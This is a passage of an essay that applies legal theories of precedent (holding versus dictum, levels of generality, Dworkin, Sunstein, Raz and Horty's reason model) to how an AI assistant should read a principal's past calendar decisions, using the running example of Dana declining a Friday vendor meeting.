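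American courts still rely on this passage. Coale (2024) cites *Central Virginia Community College v. Katz* (2006), in which the Supreme Court cited Marshall's reasons and declined to follow its own dicta on a point the parties had not fully debated. English judges reached a similar position. In *Quinn v Leathem* (1901), Lord Halsbury said that the facts of a case qualify any general statements in the judgment.

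Leval, drawing on his experience as a judge, gives several reasons why courts take less care with dicta. The parties rarely argue a point that will not affect who wins, and the court has no concrete facts to which it can apply the rule. Colleagues who review a draft concentrate on the result and the main reasoning, and nobody can appeal against a dictum. Most importantly, a court that decides a case on a rule must accept who wins and loses under it, whereas a dictum does not affect the outcome.

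Dana also gave up a meeting to keep Friday for writing, but her added remark that she never likes vendor calls involved no tradeoff. Nobody had asked her to consider a useful call on a free Tuesday or a contract about to expire.

### How much of the reasoning is holding?

Modern writers mostly accept Marshall's reason and disagree about how much it excludes. Dorf (1994), in *Dicta and Article III*, complains that courts use "dictum" for two different things. One is an aside, which plays no part in either the result or the reasons for it. The other is a broad rationale that the court relied on, though a narrower one would have been enough. Dorf thinks later courts may discount asides but should treat the rationale as binding, because otherwise a judge who dislikes a precedent can reduce it to its facts and outcome without admitting to overruling it.

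One of his examples is *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on the President's power to remove officials. Nine years earlier, in a case about a postmaster, the Court had ruled that the President could remove executive officials at will. In *Humphrey's*, the Court kept that result but limited the principle to officials whose duties are purely executive. Dorf argues that the Court should have openly overruled the earlier rationale if it had good enough grounds. An agent could avoid following any of Dana's reasons in the same way, by recording only that she declined one invitation and treating everything else she said as commentary.

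Leval worries about the opposite, that courts now treat asides as law. He describes an extradition case in which a trial judge declined to follow a discussion in an earlier appeals court opinion because the discussion had played no part in that case's result. The appeals court rebuked the judge and said the discussion was binding whether or not it had been "necessary".

Abramowicz and Stearns define a holding in a way meant to avoid both errors. It consists of the propositions along the court's chosen path or paths of reasoning that the court actually decided, that rest on the facts of the case, and that lead to the judgment. Independent grounds both count, since a court may take more than one path. A broad ruling counts even where a narrower one was available, because the court chooses its path. "I keep Fridays for writing" meets all three conditions. The remark about vendor calls meets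 them only if Dana meant it as a second path to the same answer, and the assistant still has to judge that from the word "anyway", as it does under Leval's test.

The definitions give different answers when a finding favors the losing side. Suppose an appeals court finds that the police coerced a confession but upholds the conviction because the error made no difference. Dorf, and Abramowicz and Stearns, would count the finding of coercion as a holding because it was a step in the court's reasoning. Leval would not, because the finding doesn't explain why the winning side won. Similarly, Dana might decline a meeting by writing, "I do need to see this vendor soon, but not on a Friday." The first half doesn't explain why she declined, but an assistant that discarded it for that reason would miss the most useful thing she said.

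Some courts go further and follow dicta that the earlier court considered carefully. Tyler (2020), in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, finds that several state courts and one federal appeals court treat any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case as a holding, even if the result did not depend on it. McAllister (2011) reports that practice ranges from treating dicta as formally binding to dismissing them outright. McAllister also quotes a state court's description of an intermediate kind, a point that counsel argued and the court deliberately decided although the outcome did not require it. The case for deferring to these considered dicta is that the court did investigate the question, so Marshall's reason no longer applies.

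Abramowicz and Stearns answer that careful consideration is not enough to make a judge's remark binding. If it were, judges could settle any issue they felt strongly about by writing a thorough opinion on it. Leval adds the constitutional objection that federal courts have authority to decide cases, and make law only as a consequence of doing so. He quotes Judge Henry Friendly, who said that a judge cannot turn dictum into decision by "waving a wand and uttering the word 'hold'".

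In practice, lower courts seldom distinguish binding holdings from nonbinding dicta. In *Dicta, Schmicta*, Klein and Devins (2013) found that federal appeals courts meaningfully invoke the distinction in about one case in 4,000, and federal trial courts in about one in 2,000. These rates count all cases, most of which presumably involve no doubtful dictum. Even so, Klein and Devins conclude that lower courts hardly ever refuse to follow a higher court's statement because it is dictum. Subordinates tend to obey statements from above, and developers should probably expect the same of agents.

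### A weak ruling can be strong evidence

Dana can bind her assistant with a remark that goes beyond the question she is answering. If she is asked about one Friday meeting and tells the assistant to turn down vendor calls from now on, it must do so. One of the two reasons Dorf distinguishes for discounting dicta is that courts lack the legitimate authority to make rules beyond their cases. That reason doesn't apply to Dana, who has full authority over her own calendar. Abramowicz and Stearns's objection to considered dicta also loses its force, because it concerns judges claiming power they don't have.

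The assistant can still learn a good deal about what Dana wants from a remark she did not intend as a rule, depending on how carefully she made it. In the terms of the previous section, such a remark has theoretical authority but not practical authority.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that Dana would want it to decline a Tuesday vendor call. If she would, there is a 40% chance that she would make a remark like this one. If she only finds such calls tedious, there is a 10% chance. After the remark, the probability that she wants the call declined is

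(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.63

Dana's brief grumble doubles the probability that she would not want the call, but there is still more than one chance in three that she would. If she had said it after looking through a month of vendor calls, so that there was only a 2% chance of her saying it without meaning it, the probability would rise to about 90%. Considered dicta deserve more deference because they are stronger evidence of what the speaker wants, and this argument applies to agents better than the rest of the debate does.

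An ordinary Friday meeting needs no such estimate, because her decision already covers it.

### Telling an aside from an instruction

Since any clear statement from Dana can bind the assistant, it needs to recognize when she is making one. Judges have trouble with this too. In *United States v. Ronder* (1981), Judge Jon Newman set out a procedure for trial judges to follow when a jury sends them a note. Leval, then a trial judge, took it as a requirement, since nothing in the opinion suggested otherwise. Newman later described it to him as a preferred procedure and "gratuitous advice", but the appeals court treated departures from it as errors. Leval admired the procedure but thought the court should have labeled it a recommendation, so that trial judges would keep thinking about better ones.

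An agent could sort most of what Dana says into instructions, parts of a decision, and asides. A statement is an instruction if it tells the agent what to do or not to do, and Dana means the agent to act on it without hearing from her again. For any other statement, the agent should try Leval's reversal. If reversing the statement would take away the reason for her answer, it is part of the decision. Otherwise, it is an aside, and the agent should use it only as evidence.

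| What Dana adds to "Decline it" | Does it direct the agent? | Does reversing it remove her reason? | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I keep Fridays for writing" | No | Yes | Part of the decision |
| "I never like vendor calls anyway" | No | No | Evidence |
| "Don't book any more vendor calls" | Yes | No | Instruction |
| "But ask me if it's about the contract" | Yes | No | Instruction that limits the others |
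| "You could suggest email instead" | It permits but does not require | No | Advice, which the agent may depart from for a good reason |

In a court, Dana's remark about the contract would be a dictum, because the invitation she was deciding on had nothing to do with a contract. Judge Michael Boudin defended such dicta in a memorandum to Leval. He argued that if a court says facts A, B and C are enough for a claim but D would defeat it, the comment about D keeps later courts from reading the holding too broadly. Leval agreed, but warned that a court deciding a case that involved D might find the question harder than it had looked. Dana's assistant can follow such a limit at once, because if she drew it too widely, the usual result is that the assistant asks her an unnecessary question.

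The rule has an obvious weakness: people often give instructions indirectly. A manager who tells a new assistant "I never like vendor calls" may well be asking for fewer of them, and an assistant who waits for an imperative will seem obtuse. Tone and setting can help the assistant tell an instruction from a grumble. Leval says that forceful language does not turn a dictum into a holding, but from Dana it would be some evidence that she meant to lay down a rule. So would the same remark in answer to "How should I handle vendors?" As an afterthought to a question about one Friday, it is more likely a grumble. If the assistant wrongly treats it as a grumble, Dana will have to deal with a vendor call she didn't want, but if it wrongly treats it as a rule, she could miss calls she wanted without knowing it.

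An agent can tell a decision from a passing remark only if its records keep the two apart. Leval partly blames computer research for the rise of dicta, because lawyers and judges now find a sentence by searching and quote it without checking what role it played in the opinion. An agent that searches its notes for "vendor" and finds "Dana never likes vendor calls" could make the same mistake. A better note would read: "Declined a vendor's Friday meeting. Reason given: keeps Fridays for writing. Added afterwards that she never likes vendor calls; gave no instruction about them."

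## How broadly should one decision be read?

Dana's refusal fits both a rule about vendors on Fridays and a rule about everyone on Fridays, so her assistant can't determine how broadly to apply it, even from an exact record of the decision. Lawyers call this choosing a level of generality, which means deciding how abstractly to describe the facts of a decision when drawing a rule from it. A more abstract description produces a rule that covers more new cases.

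### The snail in the ginger beer

The standard example is *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a Scottish appeal decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Mrs Donoghue said that in August 1928 a friend bought her ice cream and ginger beer at a café in Paisley. The ginger beer came in a sealed bottle of dark glass. She had drunk some when her friend poured out the rest, and a decomposing snail floated out. She suffered shock and severe gastroenteritis, and sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, for £500.

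Mrs Donoghue had no contract with anyone because her friend had paid. Stevenson's lawyers argued that a manufacturer owed no duty of care to a consumer he had no contract with, unless the product was dangerous in itself or he knew it was dangerous. The Scottish appeal court had dismissed her claim, following its earlier decision about a mouse in a ginger beer bottle. The Lords held, by three votes to two, that Stevenson owed her a duty to take care, assuming her story was true.

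The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the bottle of ginger beer fits several descriptions. Each description gives a different rule, and Mrs Donoghue wins under all of them.

| The bottle as | Whom the rule binds | A new case it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| A beverage | Makers of drinks | A mouse in a bottle of lemonade |
| A consumable | Makers of food and drink | Glass in a loaf of bread |
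| An article for human use | Makers of anything people use | A shirt that burns the skin |
| A thing that can injure if someone makes it carelessly | Makers of almost anything | A house with a weak ceiling |

Lord Atkin, in the majority, stated the law both broadly and narrowly in the same speech. His broad version, the neighbour principle, is that people must take reasonable care not to injure anyone so closely affected by their acts that they ought to have that person in mind. This covers careless drivers as well as careless bottlers. His closing version applies only to a manufacturer who means a product to reach the consumer as it left the factory, with no reasonable chance for anyone to examine it on the way, and who knows that carelessness will cause injury. He declined to say whether British law would extend the duty to the maker of a defective car, as a New York court had done, because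 the first buyer might have had a chance to inspect the car. He also warned that the more general a definition is, the more likely it is to leave out something essential or include something that isn't.

The dissenters thought there was no place to stop extending the duty. Lord Buckmaster said it would have to cover every article, and he could see no reason why it shouldn't cover houses. "If one step, why not fifty?" he asked, echoing a judge who in 1842 had refused to compensate a man hurt by a badly made coach. Lord Tomlin thought it would logically have to extend to everyone who makes or repairs anything. Atkin treated the sealed bottle as part of the rule, but Tomlin thought it had no bearing on whether Stevenson owed a duty and only made his carelessness easier to prove.

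### Why logic does not settle the level

Julius Stone's objection to Goodhart's material facts, that one fact can yield several holdings, is part of his wider argument that courts often present a conclusion as logically inevitable when logic leaves the choice open. In *Donoghue*, the bottle could be described in the four ways listed in the table. The snail could be described as a snail, any foreign body or any hidden defect. Stevenson could be described as a maker of drinks, any manufacturer, or anyone who makes or repairs things. The harm could be described as illness or any injury. Together, these descriptions give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible rules under which Mrs Donoghue wins.

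Stone's argument also weakens the dissents. A court can apply a rule only as far as its reasons support, even though Buckmaster and Tomlin were right that logic alone sets no limit between ginger beer and houses. If a shopkeeper or customer could have been expected to find the defect, there is less reason to blame the manufacturer for the injury. Atkin's condition about inspection is therefore not arbitrary, though it may not be the best limit.

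In practice, judges rarely have to choose among all 72 rules. According to the encyclopedia, a court's reasoning usually supports one level of generality over the others, although sometimes the level stays unclear, and sometimes a court gives examples of a category without defining it. Later cases then help settle how broad the rule is. A paper from the Supreme Court of Western Australia recounts that the Privy Council, which heard appeals from British territories overseas, stated the holding of *Donoghue* a little more than three years after that decision. The case before it concerned woollen underwear containing a chemical that gave the buyer dermatitis, so the rule plainly was not limited to food and drink.

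Dana's reason helps her assistant in the same way, but the assistant can also read a reason more or less broadly. She might be protecting her current manuscript, any writing, or any work that needs a quiet day. Her words best fit the second reading but don't rule out the other two, and the difference will matter once the manuscript is finished.

### Dworkin: the principle that best justifies the decisions

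The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should choose a rule by asking what would justify past decisions. As Caputo explains, a judge starts with several candidate interpretations and discards any that don't match most of the important precedents, a test Dworkin calls "fit." The judge then picks the remaining candidate that shows the legal record in its best moral light. Dworkin imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, who could do this for a whole legal system.

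To fit past decisions, an interpretation must state a principle as well as match their results. Dworkin's main example was *McLoughlin v O'Brian* (1983), about a mother who suffered shock when she saw her injured family in hospital. Earlier decisions had compensated people who suffered shock at the scene of an accident. One of Dworkin's six candidate interpretations therefore allowed compensation for shock at the scene but not for shock later. Hercules rejects this candidate because it states no principle of justice and so doesn't explain why a mother at the hospital deserves less than a mother at the roadside.

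The reading "Dana declines Friday meetings with vendors" matches what she did but doesn't explain why she would turn down vendors on Fridays in particular. "Dana protects a day for writing" explains that, and it is consistent with her accepting an occasional Friday lunch. On Dworkin's approach, the assistant should therefore read her decision broadly enough to cover the colleague's Friday meeting. When a principal has given a reason, this approach seems roughly right, and it is what most people would expect of a good human assistant.

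The method's results are hard to predict, however. Dworkin accepted that when justice and the community's sense of fairness conflict, each judge must rely on a personal working view of the law, which he called "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis". Caputo thinks this gives up on specifying future decisions in advance. That is a serious problem for Dana, who relies on knowing what her assistant will do when she isn't watching.

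Looking for the best moral light also suits a legal system better than a person. A state that uses force against its citizens arguably owes them a coherent set of principles, but Dana has no such duty when she manages her calendar. An assistant that looked for the most admirable explanation of her choices might decide that she turns vendors away because she objects to sales pressure on principle, and start refusing product demonstrations she had been looking forward to. It should look for the explanation most likely to be true, even if it is that she was tired. The assistant would still look for reasons behind decisions, as Dworkin did, but it would drop the moral ranking that was central to his theory.

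Hercules also has an authority that Dana's assistant lacks. A candidate has to match only most of the important precedents, so he may treat the rest as mistakes. If the best explanation of ten decisions conflicts with an eleventh, the assistant still has to follow the eleventh in any case it directly covers.

### Sunstein: no broader than the case requires

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) recommends that judges stay at the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case, and go higher only when necessary. The result is what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement (*Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, 1995), in which people agree on an outcome and a narrow explanation for it, but not on the underlying principle. People who disagree about an abstraction can look for agreement on something more particular. For example,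 two people can support the same law protecting endangered species even if one believes we have a duty to nature and the other thinks an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

Sunstein's reasons mostly concern the position of judges. Judges are numerous, disagree about basic values, and have to decide many cases quickly. Narrow rulings let them do so without attacking one another's deepest commitments, and reduce the risk of a large mistake. An 1883 case about unsafe staging, part of the history of *Donoghue*, is an example. One judge proposed a general duty of care much like Atkin's. His two colleagues agreed that the injured man should win, but declined to adopt the broader principle because they did not need it to decide the case.

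The main objection is that a narrow ruling still requires a judgment about which similarities matter, since any two cases resemble each other in countless ways. Caputo reports that Sunstein accepts this but replies that general principles do no better and may restrain judges less. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Holmes upheld the forced sterilization of a woman in a state institution. He drew an analogy with compulsory vaccination, but Sunstein argues that the decision really rested on a sweeping idea of public welfare, which Holmes never tested against precedents that pointed the other way. In later writing on AI and analogy, Sunstein concedes that someone reasoning from cases must ask which principle "is actually better". Caputo thinks this brings Sunstein close to Dworkin.

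It is also unclear what counts as low. Sunstein says that the term is relative, like "big" or "old", and that no algorithm separates a high-level theory from an intermediate one. "Friday meetings with vendors" is narrow compared with "all Friday meetings" but broad compared with "Friday meetings with vendors who have already rescheduled". If Dana's assistant took the advice to its limit, it would confine each of her decisions to its own facts and learn nothing from her.

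Several of Sunstein's reasons don't apply to Dana, because they concern reaching agreement with others and she decides alone. They apply much better to an organization. Suppose the five partners in a firm all refuse a business-class ticket for a two-hour flight. Two object to the price, two to the emissions, and one to how it would look to clients. The firm's travel agent can safely conclude that the partners don't want business class on short flights. It can't tell whether they would accept a cheap upgrade or a first-class train ticket, because their reasons support different answers. If it treated one of those reasons as the firm's, it would be deciding for the partners which reason matters most, a question they have never discussed.

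For a single principal, the remaining argument for reading decisions narrowly is that broad readings leave more room for error. An assistant can handle Dana's calendar well without a complete theory of what she values, and the more of her life such a theory covers, the more mistakes it can contain.

### Caputo's use of the two theories in AI alignment

Caputo pairs each theory with a method for aligning AI systems. He compares Dworkin's with Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which developers write a list of principles and the model learns to prefer outputs that match them. In his comparison, fit corresponds to the early stage of training, when a model learns patterns from a huge body of text. Justification corresponds to the later stage, when the model learns to choose among possible outputs using the written principles. Caputo admits that the match is imperfect, because a model in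 early training fits almost all the data developers give it, whereas Hercules rejects interpretations that state no principle of justice.

Anthropic's researchers tried replacing a detailed list of principles with a single one, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model detected harmful outputs better than one trained on human ratings, but more specific principles gave the developers finer control. The researchers also noted that the model has to infer what "good for humanity" means from its training data, and that its interpretation is hard to check in advance. Caputo proposes ranking the principles to settle which should prevail in a conflict, and adding decided cases to show what each one means.

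He pairs Sunstein with the case-based approach of Feng, Chen, Zhang and their colleagues. They began with a small set of cases, some from an internet forum for legal questions. Experts discussed how an AI system should respond to each case and named the facts that affected their view, such as where the user lives or whether a vulnerable person is involved. A language model then changed those facts to create variants of each case, and members of the public judged the responses. If people accept a response when the user is 30 but reject it when the user is 13, they have agreed on a low-level principle about age, even if their reasons differ.

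Caputo objects that this method explores only the facts that experts already thought important. It also has Sunstein's difficulty, because it relies only on the experts' opinion to determine which similarities matter. He would have members of the public choose principles, let a model generate cases that test them, and ask the public to decide those cases. The model could rely on an answer when people who started from different principles agree on it. Caputo offers this as a design for experiments and reports no results, so its practical value is still unknown.

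Caputo is mainly concerned with models that serve a whole society, but an assistant can use the same technique with one person. It can take Dana's refusal, change one fact at a time, and ask itself whether she would still refuse. Replacing the vendor with a colleague, for example, helps show whether the refusal was about vendors or about Fridays. If the assistant can't tell what Dana would say, it can ask her about that case. Caputo's objection also applies here, because an assistant that never thinks to vary the contract's expiry date will not discover that the date matters.

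### What three refusals can show

Suppose Dana declines three Friday meetings with vendors, each time with just "no". The three refusals together may support the narrow rule (no Friday meetings with vendors) more strongly than the first did alone, depending on how the three requests came to her.

Cognitive psychologists have a Bayesian model of how people generalize from examples. The learner starts with several possible rules, treats each rule h as the set of cases it covers, and gives it a prior probability P(h). After seeing examples x, the learner updates by Bayes' theorem:

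P(h | x) ∝ P(x | h) · P(h)

The probability that the true rule covers a new case is then the sum of the updated probabilities of all the rules that cover that case.

If someone draws examples at random from the cases the true rule covers, a rule covering |h| cases gives each example a probability of 1/|h|, and n independent examples a probability of 1/|h|ⁿ. Each example that fits both a small rule and a large one therefore raises the probability of the small rule relative to the large one. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, calls this the size principle and credits it to models by Tenenbaum, Griffiths and others. For example, someone illustrating the word "fruit" would be unlikely to pick three apples.

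For Dana, take three rules, each containing the one before. The sizes and priors are invented.

| Rule | Possible cases | Prior | After three refusals, if the cases are drawn from the rule | After three refusals, if the cases merely arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday meetings with vendors | 5 | 0.2 | 0.961 | 0.2 |
| Friday meetings with any outsider | 20 | 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.5 |
| All Friday meetings | 50 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.3 |

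The fourth column comes from dividing each prior by the cube of the rule's size. This gives 0.2/5³ = 0.0016 for the narrowest rule, 0.5/20³ = 0.0000625 for the middle one and 0.3/50³ = 0.0000024 for the broadest. Dividing each result by their total gives the probabilities in the table. Only the two broader rules cover a journalist's request for a Friday meeting, so the probability that Dana's rule covers it falls from 80% to about 4%.

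The last column is for a different process, in which vendors send invitations for their own reasons and Dana then decides whether to accept. Her rule doesn't affect the probability that three vendors write to her, and she declines every invitation under all three rules. The refusals are therefore equally likely under each rule, so the probabilities of the rules don't change. The probability that Dana's rule covers the journalist's meeting is still 80%.

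An agent is usually in this second situation, because its principal decides cases as they come up. If Dana's assistant applied the size principle here, it would treat the requests that happened to arrive as if Dana had picked them to illustrate her rule. A run of similar refusals doesn't strengthen the case for a narrow rule, because she hasn't yet had the chance to refuse anything else.

The assistant learns much more from different cases. If Dana accepts the journalist's meeting, both broader rules are wrong, leaving only the narrowest. If she declines it, the narrowest rule is wrong, and the probability that she means all Fridays rises from 30% to 37.5%. The assistant can learn even more from a reason. If she would be ten times as likely to mention her writing under a rule covering all Fridays as under either of the others, one such remark would raise the probability of the broadest rule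 from 30% to about 81%.

The size principle does apply when Dana chooses the examples herself, as when she forwards three old vendor invitations with the message "turn down things like these". If she had meant all Friday meetings, she would probably have included a colleague's invitation. The principle also applies, less obviously, when the assistant finds a folder that contains only the invitations she declined. If all kinds of people asked for Fridays in similar numbers and every invitation in the folder came from a vendor, that is some evidence that she was turning down vendors rather than Friday meetings in general. The assistant would do better to find out what she accepted.

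People do seem to notice the difference. Fernbach found that people followed the size principle more often when the experiment made clear that the examples came from the category in question, but even then they did not follow it consistently. So even a human assistant might not take the hint Dana intended with her three forwarded invitations.

### Earlier work on inferring goals from behavior

AI researchers met the same problem when they tried to infer people's goals from their behavior. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) considers a designer who writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behavior, with certain environments in mind. It proposes that the robot treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wants, and it applies the Boltzmann model to the designer's choice of formula. Under this model, the designer is more likely to choose a formula that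 would make the robot perform better in those environments, judged by the designer's true goal.

In their example, the designer has a robot cross grass and dirt and never thinks about lava, which the robot later meets. The original environment had no lava, so the formula worked equally well there whether the designer hates lava or doesn't mind it. The robot therefore can't infer from the formula whether to avoid lava. It does avoid it, but only because the researchers made it plan cautiously when it was unsure of the goal. Dana's refusals are just as uninformative about journalists, so any caution the assistant shows there must come from something else.

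Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Behavior depends on both what people want and how they turn wants into actions, and an observer cannot separate the two from behavior alone. Dana's refusals fit a person who dislikes Friday meetings and chooses well, but also someone who loves them and always chooses the opposite of what she wants. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the absurd explanations can be about as simple as the sensible one. The observer has to assume something about how people choose that cannot be learned from the choices themselves. Stone's argument is related, since in both cases the record of decisions fits too many explanations.

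Later researchers mostly sought more information about what the person wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann et al., 2018) has the system ask the designer questions chosen to reduce its uncertainty. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of human feedback as choices from a set of options, so what a choice reveals depends on what else the person could have chosen. By that standard, Dana's three refusals reveal little, because each time she could only accept or decline a vendor.

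### What justifies a narrow reading?

If the refusals themselves don't favor the narrow rule, an assistant needs another reason to read them narrowly. One reason is that Dana has decided about vendors but not about journalists. The assistant may be 80% sure that she would turn the journalist away, but that is a prediction about a decision she hasn't made. Another reason may be that reading the refusals too broadly would do more harm than reading them too narrowly.

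A narrow reading also lets the assistant find out whether it is wrong. If it adopts the broad rule and declines the journalist's invitation, Dana never sees the one case that could have corrected the rule. The assistant could keep declining invitations for years without anyone disputing a refusal. Under a narrow reading, the assistant passes the journalist's invitation to her, and her answer eliminates at least one of the three rules.

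These arguments are weaker when Dana has given a reason. If she has said "I keep Fridays for writing", an assistant that asks about every new kind of Friday visitor is ignoring that reason.

How broadly an agent should read a decision also depends on the kind of decision. The assistant declines invitations in Dana's name, so a narrow reading of Dana's decision to decline one limits what it does on its own. A narrow reading of a prohibition gives the assistant more freedom to act. If Dana says "don't send that draft to the client" to an assistant that normally sends documents without asking, the narrowest reading lets it send the next draft, or send the same one to the client's lawyer. The cautious course is to read narrowly the decisions that let the assistant act alone, and to read prohibitions more broadly until Dana says how far they go.

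## When may an agent treat a new case differently?

No matter how carefully Dana's assistant reads her refusal, it will eventually face a case that the refusal seems to cover but that she might want to treat differently, such as the Friday call on the day the vendor's contract expires. The assistant must then decide whether it may distinguish her refusal, as a court distinguishes a precedent.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's trust dispute, a court ruled that a recipient who had paid nothing for the property had to restore it. Suppose a second recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The first ruling covers her because it makes no exception for people who have borrowed against the property. A later court may still treat her case differently and let her keep the property, by ruling that recipients who have relied on a gift to their own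 disadvantage need not give it back.

### A household with precedents

The philosopher John Horty uses the example of a family to explain the limits on this power. Jack and Jo have two children, Emma, who is nine, and Max, who is twelve. The parents have agreed to treat each other's decisions about the children as precedents. One night Emma asks Jo if she can stay up and watch television. She has done her chores and her homework but hasn't finished her dinner. Jo says yes because Emma is now nine. The next day Max asks Jack the same thing. Like Emma, he has done his chores and left some of his dinner, but he hasn't done his homework, and Jack says no for that reason.

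Max objects that the household now has a rule that children of nine or over can stay up. Jack can answer that Emma had done her homework. Probably the most common view among legal theorists is that Jack has changed Jo's rule to one that lets children of nine or over stay up unless they haven't done their homework.

If Jack could change the rule however he liked, Jo's decision would not limit him at all. Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, therefore set two conditions on later changes:

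1. A change may only narrow the rule, by adding a further restriction.
2. The narrowed rule must still support the result in the original case, and in any later case that relied on the rule.

Jack's exception meets both conditions. The new rule applies to fewer children than the old one, and Emma can still stay up. He would break the first condition if he changed the rule to "girls can stay up". That excludes Max, but it also covers a seven-year-old girl, whom Jo's rule did not cover. He would break the second if he changed it to "children of nine or over who have finished their dinner can stay up", because Emma hadn't finished hers.

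Suppose Dana's assistant starts with the rule "decline Friday meetings". It could add "unless a contract is about to expire" and meet both conditions. Changing the rule to "decline vendor meetings" would break the first condition, because the rule would also apply to vendor meetings on Tuesdays. "Decline Friday meetings unless the meeting has already moved once" would break the second, because the meeting Dana declined had already moved once and would now be exempt.

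### Can a rule bind a court that may rewrite it?

Alexander and Sherwin (2004) argue in *Judges as Rulemakers* that these conditions leave judges too much freedom. If judges reasoned flawlessly, they argue, past decisions should have only the weight they naturally carry in moral reasoning. But judges make mistakes, and they will make fewer if they treat the rules in earlier decisions as authoritative. A rule can't prevent those mistakes if judges may revise it whenever they think it gives the wrong answer, because they will sometimes be wrong about that. Raz's conditions don't help much, in their view, since a judge can nearly always find some fact that was absent from the earlier case and turn it into an exception.

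The philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2022) describes a similar doubt among legal realists such as Karl Llewellyn and Julius Stone. They worry that judges can often distinguish an unwelcome precedent quite properly, because distinguishing depends on judging which similarities are relevant.

Grant Lamond replies that a precedent is a decision about a particular set of facts, not a rule. He makes this argument in *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005), whose introduction appears in the blog post *Rules and Precedents* (2024). On his view, the court weighed the reasons on each side and found some of them sufficient for its result. Later courts must treat that decision as correct, but it doesn't settle what they should do when the facts are different. They must either follow the precedent or distinguish it, and a court that distinguishes it leaves everything the earlier court decided in place.

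Lamond finds support for this in how lawyers talk. They think the law has changed when a court overrules a decision, but when a court distinguishes one, they usually think the law already contained the distinction, though nobody had mentioned it. The rule view also makes it hard to explain why a lower court, which can't overrule a higher court's decisions, should be able to narrow the higher court's rules.

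Dana's assistant has no authority to amend her rules either, so if distinguishing a case meant amending a rule, the assistant would need her permission. On Lamond's account, an assistant that doesn't apply her refusal to the contract call is only recognizing that she has never decided what to do about an expiring contract.

McBride (2018) argues in *No Reasons* that the core of Lamond's account gives the same results as Raz's, so their disagreement may matter less than it seems. But it helps show which of Dana's statements her assistant may distinguish. If she says "decline every Friday invitation until June", she is laying down a rule, and an assistant that looked for exceptions would defeat the rule's purpose. Alexander and Sherwin accept that rules can seem resistant to change, but that is less of a drawback for Dana, who can change hers whenever she likes. When she turned down the vendor,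 she decided one case and gave a reason, which is much closer to what Lamond describes.

### The reason model

Horty turned Lamond's idea into a formal model, the reason model, which represents each case by its factors. A factor is a fact that counts for one outcome or the other. In the notation of Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, a decided case has three parts:

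c = (s, X, x)

Here s is the set of factors present, x is the outcome, and X is the reason, meaning the factors favoring x that the decision maker treated as sufficient. The decision shows that X outranks all the opposing factors that were present, taken together. X must then also outrank any smaller collection of them, and it still does so if further factors support it. So if Y is a set of factors favoring x, and Y′ is a set favoring the opposite outcome, the case establishes that

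Y′ < Y whenever X ⊆ Y and Y′ ⊆ s.

A new decision is permissible if it doesn't reverse a ranking that earlier decisions set. This model assumes that the earlier decisions are consistent with one another, and *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) points out that the model cannot handle conflicting precedents.

Emma's age, finished chores and finished homework favored letting her stay up, and her unfinished dinner counted against it. Jo let her stay up because of her age, so being nine or over outranks an unfinished dinner. When Jack refused Max, he ranked unfinished homework above being nine or over and having done the chores. Jo never made that comparison, so the two decisions are compatible. If Max had done his homework, Jack would have had to let him stay up, because only the unfinished dinner would have counted against him.

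The model also limits the reasons Jack can give. He can refuse Max, but his reason has to include the homework, which is the new factor in Max's case. If he refused because of the dinner alone, he would be ranking an unfinished dinner above Max's age and finished chores, and Jo's decision already implies the opposite.

Horty proves that the reason model permits the same decisions as a precise version of Raz's conditions, in which each change to a rule is an exception for the reason behind the new decision. This equivalence explains why the conditions take the form they do. An exception for unfinished homework leaves Jo's ranking alone, but an exception for an unfinished dinner would reverse it and also require Emma to go to bed.

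On a looser reading, Raz's conditions let an agent treat a new case differently without a reason for doing so. Dana's assistant could narrow "decline Friday meetings" to "decline Friday meetings with vendors" and then accept a colleague's Friday meeting. The narrower rule appears to meet both conditions, because it covers fewer cases and still supports her refusal. Under the reason model, the assistant needs a reason for accepting beyond the fact that the colleague isn't a vendor, and it must check whether Dana has already ranked that reason below keeping Friday free.

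### The a fortiori model

An alternative, the a fortiori model (Latin for "with stronger reason"), does not depend on the reason the earlier court gave. In this model, which Liu and colleagues call the result model, X contains every factor that favored the winning side. A precedent then controls a new case only if that side's position is at least as strong as it was in the precedent. The new case must contain all the factors that favored that side, and no opposing factors that were absent from the precedent.

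*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) discusses a real case in which the two models differ. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), an Alabama court had to decide whether the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade was a trade secret (confidential business information that the law protects). Mason had taken steps to keep the recipe secret, and his product was unique. He won, although there was evidence that others could easily copy the product.

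The court in *Mason* didn't mention the product's uniqueness when it explained why ease of copying was not decisive. Bench-Capon therefore reads the case, under the reason model, as showing that security measures alone outrank ease of copying. Under the a fortiori model, uniqueness counts as one of the factors that helped the plaintiff win, so a later defendant could distinguish *Mason* by pointing out that the new plaintiff's product is not unique.

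### Dana's refusal under the two models

Dana declined the meeting and gave as her reason that it was on a Friday. A second factor for declining was that the visitor was a vendor, and she says she never likes vendor calls. The meeting had already been moved once, which counts here as a factor for accepting because declining would delay it again. The models then give the following results for new invitations.

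| New invitation | Factors for declining | Factors for accepting | Reason model | A fortiori model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
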